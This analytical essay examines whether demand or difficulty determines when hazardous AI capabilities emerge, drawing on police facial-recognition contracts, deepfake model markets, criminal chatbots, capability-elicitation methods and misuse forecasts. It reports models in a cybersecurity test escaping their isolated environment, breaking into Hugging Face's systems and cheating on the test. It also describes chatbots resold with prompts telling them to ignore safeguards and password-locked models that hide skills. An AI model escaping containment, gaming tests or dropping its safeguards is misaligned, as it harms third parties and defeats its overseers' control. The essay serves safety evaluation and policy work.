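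More serious discoveries became public in December 2026. The US government referred to them in an announcement on 2 December, and three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical and were there from the start. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both plan to move their own systems to the newer methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

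Anthropic and OpenAI looked for this capability on purpose. They test models on cryptography before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. That is targeted effort in testing, but it is unclear from the statement whether either company had also trained its model on cryptography. The statement also leaves out which systems are affected and how much computing and expert help the work required. Both companies are deliberately withholding their methods and the exact dates.

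Skills learned in mathematics could plausibly explain the code-breaking results. AI companies have spent heavily on training models in mathematics, and cryptography rests on mathematical problems believed to be hard. Two companies also reached such results separately within months, which fits general progress better than a lucky choice of training tasks at one of them. But both companies may have trained on cryptography, and without the dates, outsiders can't judge how independent the discoveries were. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

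Low demand is a poor explanation for why such weaknesses stayed out of public view for so long. For generations, governments have paid mathematicians to break codes, and academic cryptographers build careers on attacking each other's systems. If nobody had found the weaknesses before, finding them was probably too hard for the available experts until better models made it easier.

A government may have found these weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. In the 1970s, IBM researchers and the US National Security Agency knew of a powerful code-breaking technique that academics rediscovered and published only around 1990. A weakness can therefore become public many years after someone first had the skill to find it.

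## Markets that pay for the harm itself

Some buyers of harmful AI are easier to observe than a government that secretly pays to break a code. Chinese police forces publish their contracts for facial recognition, users of an image-sharing site have posted paid requests for fake pictures of real people, and criminals advertise chatbots to one another. These buyers want the harmful use itself, so their spending is more direct evidence of demand for it than an AI company's spending on coding tasks.

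### Facial recognition for the Chinese police

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether police demand leads to new AI software, using local political unrest as a source of changes in demand. The study combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China with about 3 million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. It first tests whether unrest made the police buy more, then whether those purchases made the firms produce more software.

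About 18 more incidents of unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) led to roughly 0.7 more police contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. This means that a rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, raised contracts by 0.20 standard deviations.

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Thunderstorms affect whether people gather in the street, but they give the police no obvious reason to buy software. This method gave a larger estimate, 0.35 to 0.38. But the estimate depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 random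 divisions was 0.24.

The software also seems to reduce protest, as the police want. Weather that favours protest led to fewer incidents where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. Each additional standard deviation of facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by half when the police had also bought cameras. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so better-run local government probably doesn't fully explain the result.

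Beraja and colleagues then followed firms that won their first government contract from the police soon after a period of high unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than expected, or 48.6 per cent more. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms also produced between 4 and 10 more products, depending on the method, than firms whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest, though one of the lower estimates was indistinguishable from zero.

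Police demand therefore increased the supply of software, but this is weak evidence that it created a new capability. The researchers call most of the products "micro-inventions", and facial recognition already worked when the police bought it. The state paid for control and shops got better software as a by-product, which is the reverse of what has been suggested for Mythos Preview.

### Separating the money from the data

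A police contract pays a firm and may also give it access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its algorithms. The payment is a source of demand, and the video makes facial recognition less difficult to develop. Facial recognition needs huge numbers of faces filmed from different angles, and private firms have few other ways to get them.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, separated the two by comparing police contracts with one another. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Both kinds bring a firm money, a reputation and official contacts, so these should largely cancel out when one subtracts:

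effect of data = growth after a data-rich contract − growth after a data-scarce contract

| Additional software products after three years | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|
| After a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Further increase if the contract was data-rich | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total after a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |

By these figures, the additional data accounts for about a quarter of the growth in commercial software after a data-rich contract and a third of the growth in government software. The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the others, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result held when the researchers allowed for contract size and the prefecture's wealth, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai.

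The remaining growth can't be attributed to demand alone. Even a data-scarce contract brings some video, and a firm that has just won its first contract may have been about to grow anyway. The researchers designed the comparison to isolate the effect of data, and it isolates the effect of money much less well.

Because the state owned the cameras, it could affect both demand and difficulty with a single purchase. A private customer paying the same amount could not have supplied the same data. In an earlier version of the work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) included this in a model of directed technical change. In that model, a surveillance state's purchases may increase growth but also distort innovation and draw resources away from other work.

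### Deepfakes that cost almost nothing to train

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image or video of a real person. General image generators can draw people, but they can't accurately depict most individuals without further training on pictures of them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the generator's own weights unchanged.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such add-ons and other customised models on Civitai, a site where people share image models. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models there had the tag "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. In a sample of 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women. Most of the people depicted were actors, musicians or internet personalities, but one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram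 followers. The researchers inferred from names, tags and descriptions, without generating any images, that many of the models were meant for sexual pictures.

Training one of these models can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. At an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour, the computing would cost about 13 cents. The founder of Stability AI said the computing for its first Stable Diffusion generator was worth about $600,000 at market prices. In joint-production terms, building the general model had already covered almost all the cost of the harmful skill.

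The release of Flux in August 2024 helps to show the effect of difficulty. Flux, an open-weight image generator from Black Forest Labs, made better pictures and was easy to customise. Uploads to Civitai of models for generating images of celebrities jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. Public interest in celebrities presumably didn't jump at the same time, so the better generator is the likelier cause. But some uploads may have been new versions of existing models, and the site may also have been gaining users.

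The makers earned only about $1,500 in tips for all the celebrity models combined, or roughly 4 cents per model. Just over 2,800 people had uploaded the models. One person uploaded 975 of them, and half the uploaders shared only one. Most seem to have wanted the images for themselves, enjoyed the work or wanted attention, which counts as demand measured by effort instead of money.

Civitai also let users offer money for a particular model or image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these "bounties", posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. 404 Media found at least one for a private person with no significant public presence online, as reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*.

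Bounties paid between $5 and $6 on average, and about $27,000 in total. If the requests for real people paid about as much as the rest, they were worth less than $2,000 together. Actual payments may have been higher, because some users arranged further payments privately. Even if all 323 requests for real people had produced a model, those models would make up less than 1 per cent of the celebrity models on the site. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

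### When payment companies stepped in

In spring 2025 Civitai's card payment processors put pressure on the site. Civitai first stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. On 22 May it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, including harmless ones. It described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Card payments stopped the next day.

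Users had begun saving the models before the ban. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they organised on the chat service Discord and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That is about one seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months earlier. Many users and model makers also moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which in July also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

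Some of the activity may then have moved to the anonymous forum 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise there in July and August in the sharing of tools for making sexual deepfakes. Three quarters of the requests for such resources were for tools people could use to make images themselves. Many others asked for finished images, but few received them. This could mean the ban had made deepfakes harder to get for people who couldn't make their own. But the study's count of these requests begins in June 2025, so it can't show whether they succeeded more often before the ban.

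The ban is a poor test of what happens when makers lose their income, because they earned hardly any. Payment companies threatened the site's income, and the site removed the main way makers distributed their models. The models already on people's computers still worked, and training another one cost no more than before. The ban probably did much more to make models harder to find, especially for beginners, than to make them harder to create.

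It also coincided with two other changes, either of which could have contributed to the activity on 4chan. In early May the largest website for deepfake pornography, MrDeepFakes, closed after losing a service provider. On 19 May the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Civitai later regained card payments on a separate version of its site and credited its content moderation. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some banned models remained accessible, and that searches for coded terms in May 2026 suggested Civitai still hosted many models made for sexual deepfakes. Payment pressure changed a large company's policy within weeks, but it had much less effect on volunteers who could train a model for pennies.

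### Why criminals rarely train their own chatbots

In 2023 a seller on a criminal forum began selling WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safeguards, for about €60 to €100 a month. It used GPT-J, a free language model from 2021, which the seller claimed to have trained further on data about malicious software. The name became a brand, but most later products involved even less training.

The security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the WormGPT name and reported in June 2025 that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The sellers had mainly added instructions telling the models to ignore their safeguards. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built and private AI for cyberattacks, actually relied on several commercial and open-source products, including Google's Gemini.

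Weak demand for crime itself is a poor explanation for why dangerous AI capabilities would be slow to appear. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private. Someone who expects ransoms of that size could afford a good deal of AI training.

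The market for criminal chatbots is much smaller than the market for crime. In November 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks found one such chatbot, WormGPT 4, on sale for $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. Its Telegram channel had about 500 subscribers. If all of them had bought permanent access, the seller would have earned $110,000.

That would not pay for training a competitive language model. For gpt-oss-120b, the computing alone would have cost about $8 million. High cost therefore explains why chatbot sellers don't train models from scratch, but not why they rarely fine-tune existing ones, since fine-tuning can cost less than a single ransom.

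A cheap substitute explains this better. Let *V* be what a specially trained model would be worth to a criminal, and *S* what the best available alternative is worth after paying for it. The most that the criminal would spend on the special model is

*D* = *V* − *S*

Demand for a crime can be strong even when demand for training a criminal model is weak. Suppose a special model would help a gang earn $1 million, while an ordinary model with its safeguards removed would help it earn $950,000 after costs. The gang would pay at most $50,000 for the special model. The difference may be even smaller for some skills if OpenAI's experiment is a good guide, since training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles barely improved it.

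Criminals can use abilities that AI companies have already paid to develop, instead of funding their own. They can trick a mainstream model into helping, divide a task into harmless-looking parts, use an open-weight model, or steal someone else's access. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services and resold the access, along with instructions for making harmful images.

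If AI companies made their models harder to misuse, *S* would fall and criminals would have more reason to train their own. How much more would depend on open-weight models, since criminals could switch to those first. Open-weight models trail closed ones by an estimated 6 to 12 months, so switching might set criminals back by only that much.

These reports probably exaggerate how much criminals depend on mainstream products, because Google and Anthropic can see misuse of their own models but not a private model that a gang runs on its own computers. A gang with an unusually good model would have little reason to advertise it. The evidence is therefore better for products criminals sell than for tools they keep to themselves.

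### Comparing the three markets

| | Police facial recognition | Deepfake models | Criminal chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical buyer** | A police force with a public budget | A person paying about $5 or nothing | A criminal paying tens of dollars a month |
| **Cost of special training** | High: engineers and large amounts of video | Cents | Modest for fine-tuning, millions for a new model |
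| **Substitutes** | Mainly police officers | Photo editing, or a model that someone else has shared | Mainstream and open-weight models |
| **Who does the training** | Specialist firms | Hobbyists | Few sellers |

How much money buyers have doesn't predict whether they pay for special training. Deepfake users spend far less than ransomware gangs can afford, yet they have produced tens of thousands of custom models. A general image generator isn't trained on most people's faces, so it can't replace a model trained on a particular person. But a general language model can already write persuasive emails and working code, which is much of what an ordinary criminal needs.

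Facial recognition has a rich buyer and poor substitutes. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying it, which suggests that it replaced some of their work, but officers are a poor substitute for it because watching thousands of cameras would take an enormous number of people. A comparison of only three markets can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that someone estimating demand for a hazardous skill should ask what buyers can already get without it.

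### The markets that never formed

All three markets sell something that already works, which makes demand look more powerful than it is. Mowery and Rosenberg criticised studies of successful products for the same flaw. A study of successful contracts would leave out the police in Tampa, Florida, who connected facial-recognition software to street cameras in 2001 and gave it up two years later without having made an arrest with it. They wanted it for much the same reasons as later police forces, but the technology was too poor.

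Records of requests measure demand better than records of sales, because they include demand that nobody met. On Civitai, about 84 per cent of bounties ended with an award and 14 per cent expired. Even records of requests omit some demand, since people seldom offer money for something they believe is impossible. Someone who wanted a convincing fake video in 2015 would probably not have posted a request.

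A public offer made before the product exists avoids more of this problem. In September 2015 Zerodium, a company that buys exploits and resells them to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take control of an iPhone remotely through its web browser or a text message. About six weeks later it announced that a team had succeeded. Hackers had found ways into earlier iPhones, so this was another invention that was nearly ready, and Zerodium had an interest in publicity. But in this case, unlike most, outsiders knew how much a buyer would pay for a harmful capability before they knew that anyone could supply it.

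## What it means for capability tests

Zerodium's offer measured the demand for an exploit in dollars. A capability test could measure difficulty the same way, but most testers report only a score or whether the model passed. When a model fails, readers also need to know how hard the testers tried and whether somebody else might try harder.

### What a failed test shows

If a competent team spends a budget *B* trying to get a model to perform a hazardous task and fails, the team learns that the skill takes more than *B* to produce (*C* > *B*), but not how much more. *B* is usually small because most tests involve no special training.

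If demand decides when dangerous capabilities appear, *C* may be only slightly larger than *B*. When a model that nobody has trained for a task fails a test of it, the failure then shows only that nobody has paid for the training yet. The protein models that had seen no viral data did badly on viral proteins, and less than $80 of retraining fixed that. If difficulty decides, *C* is far above *B*, and a failed test is reassuring until general ability rises. For example, when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, an expert team gained almost nothing.

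If hazardous skills are by-products of commercial training, a model's failure on a capability test is good evidence about that model but poor evidence about the next one. For example, tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were of little use in predicting how well Mythos Preview would write exploits. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat their tests with every stronger model, even one whose developer avoided security training, as Anthropic says it did with Opus 5. Repeated testing matters most for hacking, where general progress seems to explain most of the recent gains. For viral proteins, retraining the model on public data and testing it again would be more informative.

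The threshold rule also gives a failed test a rough expiry date. If the cost of the skill falls at a rate *g*, and the most an attacker would spend is *D*, the attacker can't afford it for at least

t = ln(*B*/*D*) / *g*

Suppose testers spend $1 million on an attempt that fails, and an attacker has $50,000. The cost has to halve more than four times before the attacker can afford the same attempt. That takes over four years if the cost halves every year, but about 17 months if it halves every four months. This estimate assumes that the attacker is no more skilled than the testers and that nobody discovers a much cheaper method. If the attacker would spend more than the testers did, the failed test gives no minimum wait.

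### Five layers of the elicitation gap

An evaluator can get more out of a model by removing its refusals, improving its prompts and tools, giving it more computation at run time, fine-tuning it, or training it on new data. These layers of the elicitation gap are listed roughly in order of rising cost. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared several of them by estimating how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods they surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

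Refusals and other safeguards can hide nearly all of a skill, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7 on CyberGym. Developers can also change how often a model refuses without changing what it knows. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. A model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, it asked OpenAI to report these two kinds of failure separately.

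The effect of computation at run time has grown quickly. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's tests. Older models had tended to level off early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

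AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, reports the gain as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million extended the horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed AISI's 20-hour attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying.

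The token limit also affects how fast hacking skill seems to be improving. AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, using tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million. Applying the same correction to the earlier estimate would give a doubling time of about three months, though the two figures cover different periods.

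More run-time computation doesn't help on every task. In AISI's tests, every model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, levelled off within the model's usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. A model giving advice about a laboratory experiment usually can't do that, so extra computation probably helps less in biology than in hacking.

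| Layer | Approximate cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Low with open weights, variable with closed models | Opus 4.7 went from 7.1% to 73.1% on CyberGym |
| Prompts and tools | Mostly engineering time | Web browsing added a good deal for gpt-oss in biology and almost nothing in hacking |
| Run-time computation | About $10 per attempt on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens | The best models' horizon on security tasks went from about 2 hours to 14 |
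| Fine-tuning | From tens of dollars to over $1 million | No detectable gain in hacking for gpt-oss, up to 9.9 percentage points for smaller models |
| New training data | Under $80 when the data is public, unknown when it needs experiments | Protein models recovered almost all of the missing ability |

Adding these effects together would be a mistake, because they come from different models and tests, and one method can replace another. For example, fine-tuning may raise the success rate of a single attempt but leave little to gain from a hundred attempts.

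### Drawing out a skill or creating one

Changing a model's weights can draw out a skill it already has, as changing the prompt does, rather than create a new one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skills by training the models on prompts without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and training on one locked skill could unlock others. A few examples can't teach a model a whole subject, so the training must have revealed skills that were already there.

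Neither harmless text nor a few examples could restore the missing biology in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. The amount and content of the training data are therefore a better guide than whether the weights changed when judging if training created a skill or brought out an existing one. The model probably had the skill already if a small amount of data, or data about something else, brings it out. If the skill appears only after training on material that contains the missing knowledge, the training created it.

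Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because it strengthens things the model already does occasionally. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (*p*), the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 independent attempts and 99 per cent in 459. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises *p* to 60 per cent. This only saves money for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target, since they could already succeed by trying many times, but it gives a usable skill to an attacker who gets one chance on a live system.

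Safety testers may do better not to decide whether a skill was already in the model. Wei and colleagues distinguish the computation an attacker uses during an attack from the computation used beforehand to improve the agent, but count both toward one budget. The distinction between revealing and creating a skill still matters for deciding who is responsible. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computation. Anyone who used more than that would have been treated as making a new model.

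### What the rules assume about an adversary

Companies and governments have written rules about how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests should approximate everything that the relevant adversary could get from the model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. They also fine-tune the model in some cases, such as when OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because methods keep improving.

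OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons concerns help for novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This describes the adversary's skill but not their budget. OpenAI also says that when it fine-tunes a model below the "High" threshold, the new model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That is sensible if difficulty decides when dangerous capabilities appear. If demand decides, a modest round of fine-tuning could produce such an increase, although a developer that deliberately trained a model on attacks would have reason to expect one.

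Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to naming a budget. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it considers a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading programmes, and asks whether the model could replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic also thinks developers should consider what well-resourced attackers could do with stolen or modified weights, so fine-tuning by an adversary is relevant even to a closed model.

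The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Help that a 2023 chatbot could give would therefore count as added risk by OpenAI's standard but not by Anthropic's.

Three other documents describe the adversary more broadly: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and misuse guidance from NIST, the American standards agency.

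| Document | Version | Assumed adversary | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Novices at the "High" level for biology, experts at "Critical" | Remove refusals, use the best tools, fine-tune if the weights will be public |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | People with basic training, or a team with millions of dollars | Make a strong argument that the adversary gains little |
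| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources, for biological and similar weapons | Add tools and scaffolding that users are likely to build |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Whoever is likely to misuse the model in a given risk scenario | Match those people's methods, including fine-tuning where relevant |
| NIST | January 2025 draft | Actors whom the developer identifies itself | Compare the risk with what those actors could do without the model |

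OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework. Two weeks later, it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The adversaries in these documents are mostly people who want to cause harm. That makes sense for a closed model with good security. But a company with a legitimate use could retrain an open-weight model and publish the result. If that happens, an evaluator who assumed that only people who want to cause harm would pay for training will have set the budget too low.

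CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model. This would be useful in biology, where the same advice helps a well-equipped laboratory much more than a beginner. In hacking, a model can do more of the work itself, so the user's skill probably matters less and their budget matters more.

### Reporting a cost instead of a pass

Evaluators could report how much it costs to bring a model up to a fixed level of performance. They would choose the tasks and the required success rate in advance, then test at several budgets, each covering both preparation and run-time computation. Suppose the threshold is to exploit half the programs in a private collection, and two models get these results:

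| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| $30,000 | 4% | 22% |
| $1 million | 7% | 61% |

Both models would fail a pass-or-fail test at $1,000, so the test would not distinguish them. If B's score rises evenly with each doubling of the budget, B passes the threshold at about $370,000. A needs more than $1 million, and perhaps no amount would be enough. If neither model has caused harm, a lack of people willing to pay is a plausible explanation for B but not for A.

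Testers already use a similar measure. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5 per cent of the time, a success costs $200 on average. AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult challenges, the cost per success fell at first as they raised the spending limit on each attempt, because longer attempts solved more tasks. It then rose because the extra spending mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is an estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay.

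One objection is the expense. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would therefore cost about $7,800, which any developer can afford. But tasks that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens, and a proper test of fine-tuning could cost $1 million for each new model. Biology is even harder to test, because nobody can repeat a laboratory trial with 153 people for every release. Evaluators could run the cheap levels every time and move to the expensive ones only when the curve is still rising. AISI is trying to predict expensive results from cheap ones, and has also released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough.

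Noise can make cost estimates from small capability tests very imprecise. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If an evaluator runs a model once on each of 40 tasks and it succeeds on 30 per cent, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 44 per cent. At AISI's rate, an error of 14 points corresponds to 2.6 doublings, so the estimated cost of reaching a threshold could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction. Such an estimate can still distinguish a $1,000 skill from a $1 million one, but it is too imprecise for a rule that depends on whether the cost is $40,000 or $60,000.

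Testing can also be dangerous, because an evaluator who pays for targeted training creates a capability that nobody else had paid for. This danger is greatest when the capability was missing for lack of demand, which is also when evaluators learn the most from training the model. Even tests without such training have caused harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI then paused many evaluations until it could move them to more secure systems. Tests of Astra and other unreleased models have also revealed unknown software flaws and weaknesses in cryptography, which the testers had to keep secret or report.

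Evaluators can reduce the danger by training small models, or by using a harmless skill of similar difficulty, but then they have to argue that the result also applies to large models or to the dangerous skill. Publishing the exact cost is also risky, because potential buyers who read that $50,000 of training is enough to produce a dangerous skill would learn that the purchase is feasible. It may be wiser to give exact figures only to regulators and publish a broad range. Outsiders would then need another way to check that a developer hasn't moved its threshold after seeing the results. METR prefers that developers publish their thresholds in advance, but suggests sharing them beforehand with external reviewers as a compromise.

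Finally, a good test is also good training material. A collection of hacking tasks with an automatic grader is an RL environment, so anyone who obtains it can use it to train a model in the skill it was meant to measure. Test tasks can also end up in ordinary training data and make a model look more capable than it is. After Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about such contamination and built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The training data of later models may include descriptions of those flaws too, so the private version will also need replacing.

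## What it means for forecasts of misuse

Capability tests measure existing models, but governments and security teams often need to know what attackers will be able to do in two or five years. One way to forecast this is to extend the trend in past models' scores, which gives one date for everybody. Another is to estimate what a skill costs to produce, how fast that cost is falling and who would pay for it. This gives a different date for each buyer, and no date if nobody wants the skill.

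Extending the trend in past scores makes sense if difficulty decides when dangerous capabilities appear, because the general progress behind those scores will probably continue. It also works for capabilities that are by-products of a commercial skill, as long as companies keep paying for that skill. But if demand decides, the trend reflects only what people have paid for so far, and a new buyer can change its slope within months.

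### Dates from the threshold rule

According to the threshold rule, a funder builds a skill once its cost falls to what the funder will pay. This takes T = ln(C₀/W) / g years, where C₀ is the cost today, *W* is what the funder will pay, and *g* is the continuous annual rate at which the cost falls. Suppose a hazardous skill would cost $100 million today and the cost falls sixfold a year, so *g* is ln 6, or about 1.79. A funder willing to pay $1 million would wait ln(100) / 1.79, or about 2.6 years.

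| Budget | Wait if the cost falls sixfold a year | Wait if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| $1 million | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| $100,000 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |

At the faster rate, a funder with a hundredth of the money gets the skill only 2.6 years later. Mistakes about the starting cost also have little effect on the dates. If the skill actually costs $1 billion, every date in the sixfold column moves back by 1.3 years. A mistake about the rate matters most for the poorest funder, whose wait differs by 2.4 years between the two columns.

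The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of general ability. The rate is an average over many skills and leaves out the falling price of chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research finding that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If both rates held, the dollar cost of reaching a given level of ability would fall about 8.5-fold a year.

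In their examples, actual training costs fell more slowly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. These examples are old, but they are a reason to keep the threefold column.

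A single skill can also depend on things that don't get cheaper with better algorithms, such as laboratory results or experts who write marking schemes. Suppose $1 million of the $100 million pays for laboratory work whose price never changes, while the rest of the cost falls sixfold a year. The funder with $10 million still waits about 1.3 years, but the funders with $1 million and $100,000 can never afford the skill. For biology, a forecaster therefore needs to know which part of the cost is falling as well as how fast.

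Forecasters can make the opposite error when other training has already produced most of a capability, as with the viral predictions that took less than $80 to restore. The cost of adding the rest can then drop suddenly when a new model comes out.

### Virologists and superforecasters

Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about AI and epidemics. One question asked when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that most of the experts expected this after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

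Broad improvement in scientific reasoning is a simpler explanation for the miss than targeted training. On the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are not public, individual virologists averaged about 22 per cent in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 38 per cent. Targeted training could also explain the miss, since people who judged progress from earlier models could not have foreseen a decision to train on virology. But both companies would have had to make that decision, and pretraining already includes a great deal of published biology.

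The forecasters also had little data. The test's makers published their results in April 2025, after the survey, so nobody outside could have extrapolated from earlier models' scores. The experts may have been as wrong about existing models as about future ones. If so, their mistake is evidence of a lack of public tests more than evidence about whether demand or difficulty matters.

### Trend lines for hacking

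Forecasters of AI hacking skill have had more data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to estimate how long a security task AI models can handle. The estimate rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months from 2024 onward.

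These trends give very different dates. Going from a three-hour task to a 40-hour working week takes about 3.7 doublings, which is three years at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one. The token budget matters just as much. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex reached 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Going from 10.5 hours to 40 takes 11 months at the faster rate.

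Even the faster trends were too slow. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's revised estimate, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of Epoch's trend line. Seven months is a fairly small error for a policy that takes years to prepare, but it could be most of the time available to a company deciding when to replace vulnerable software.

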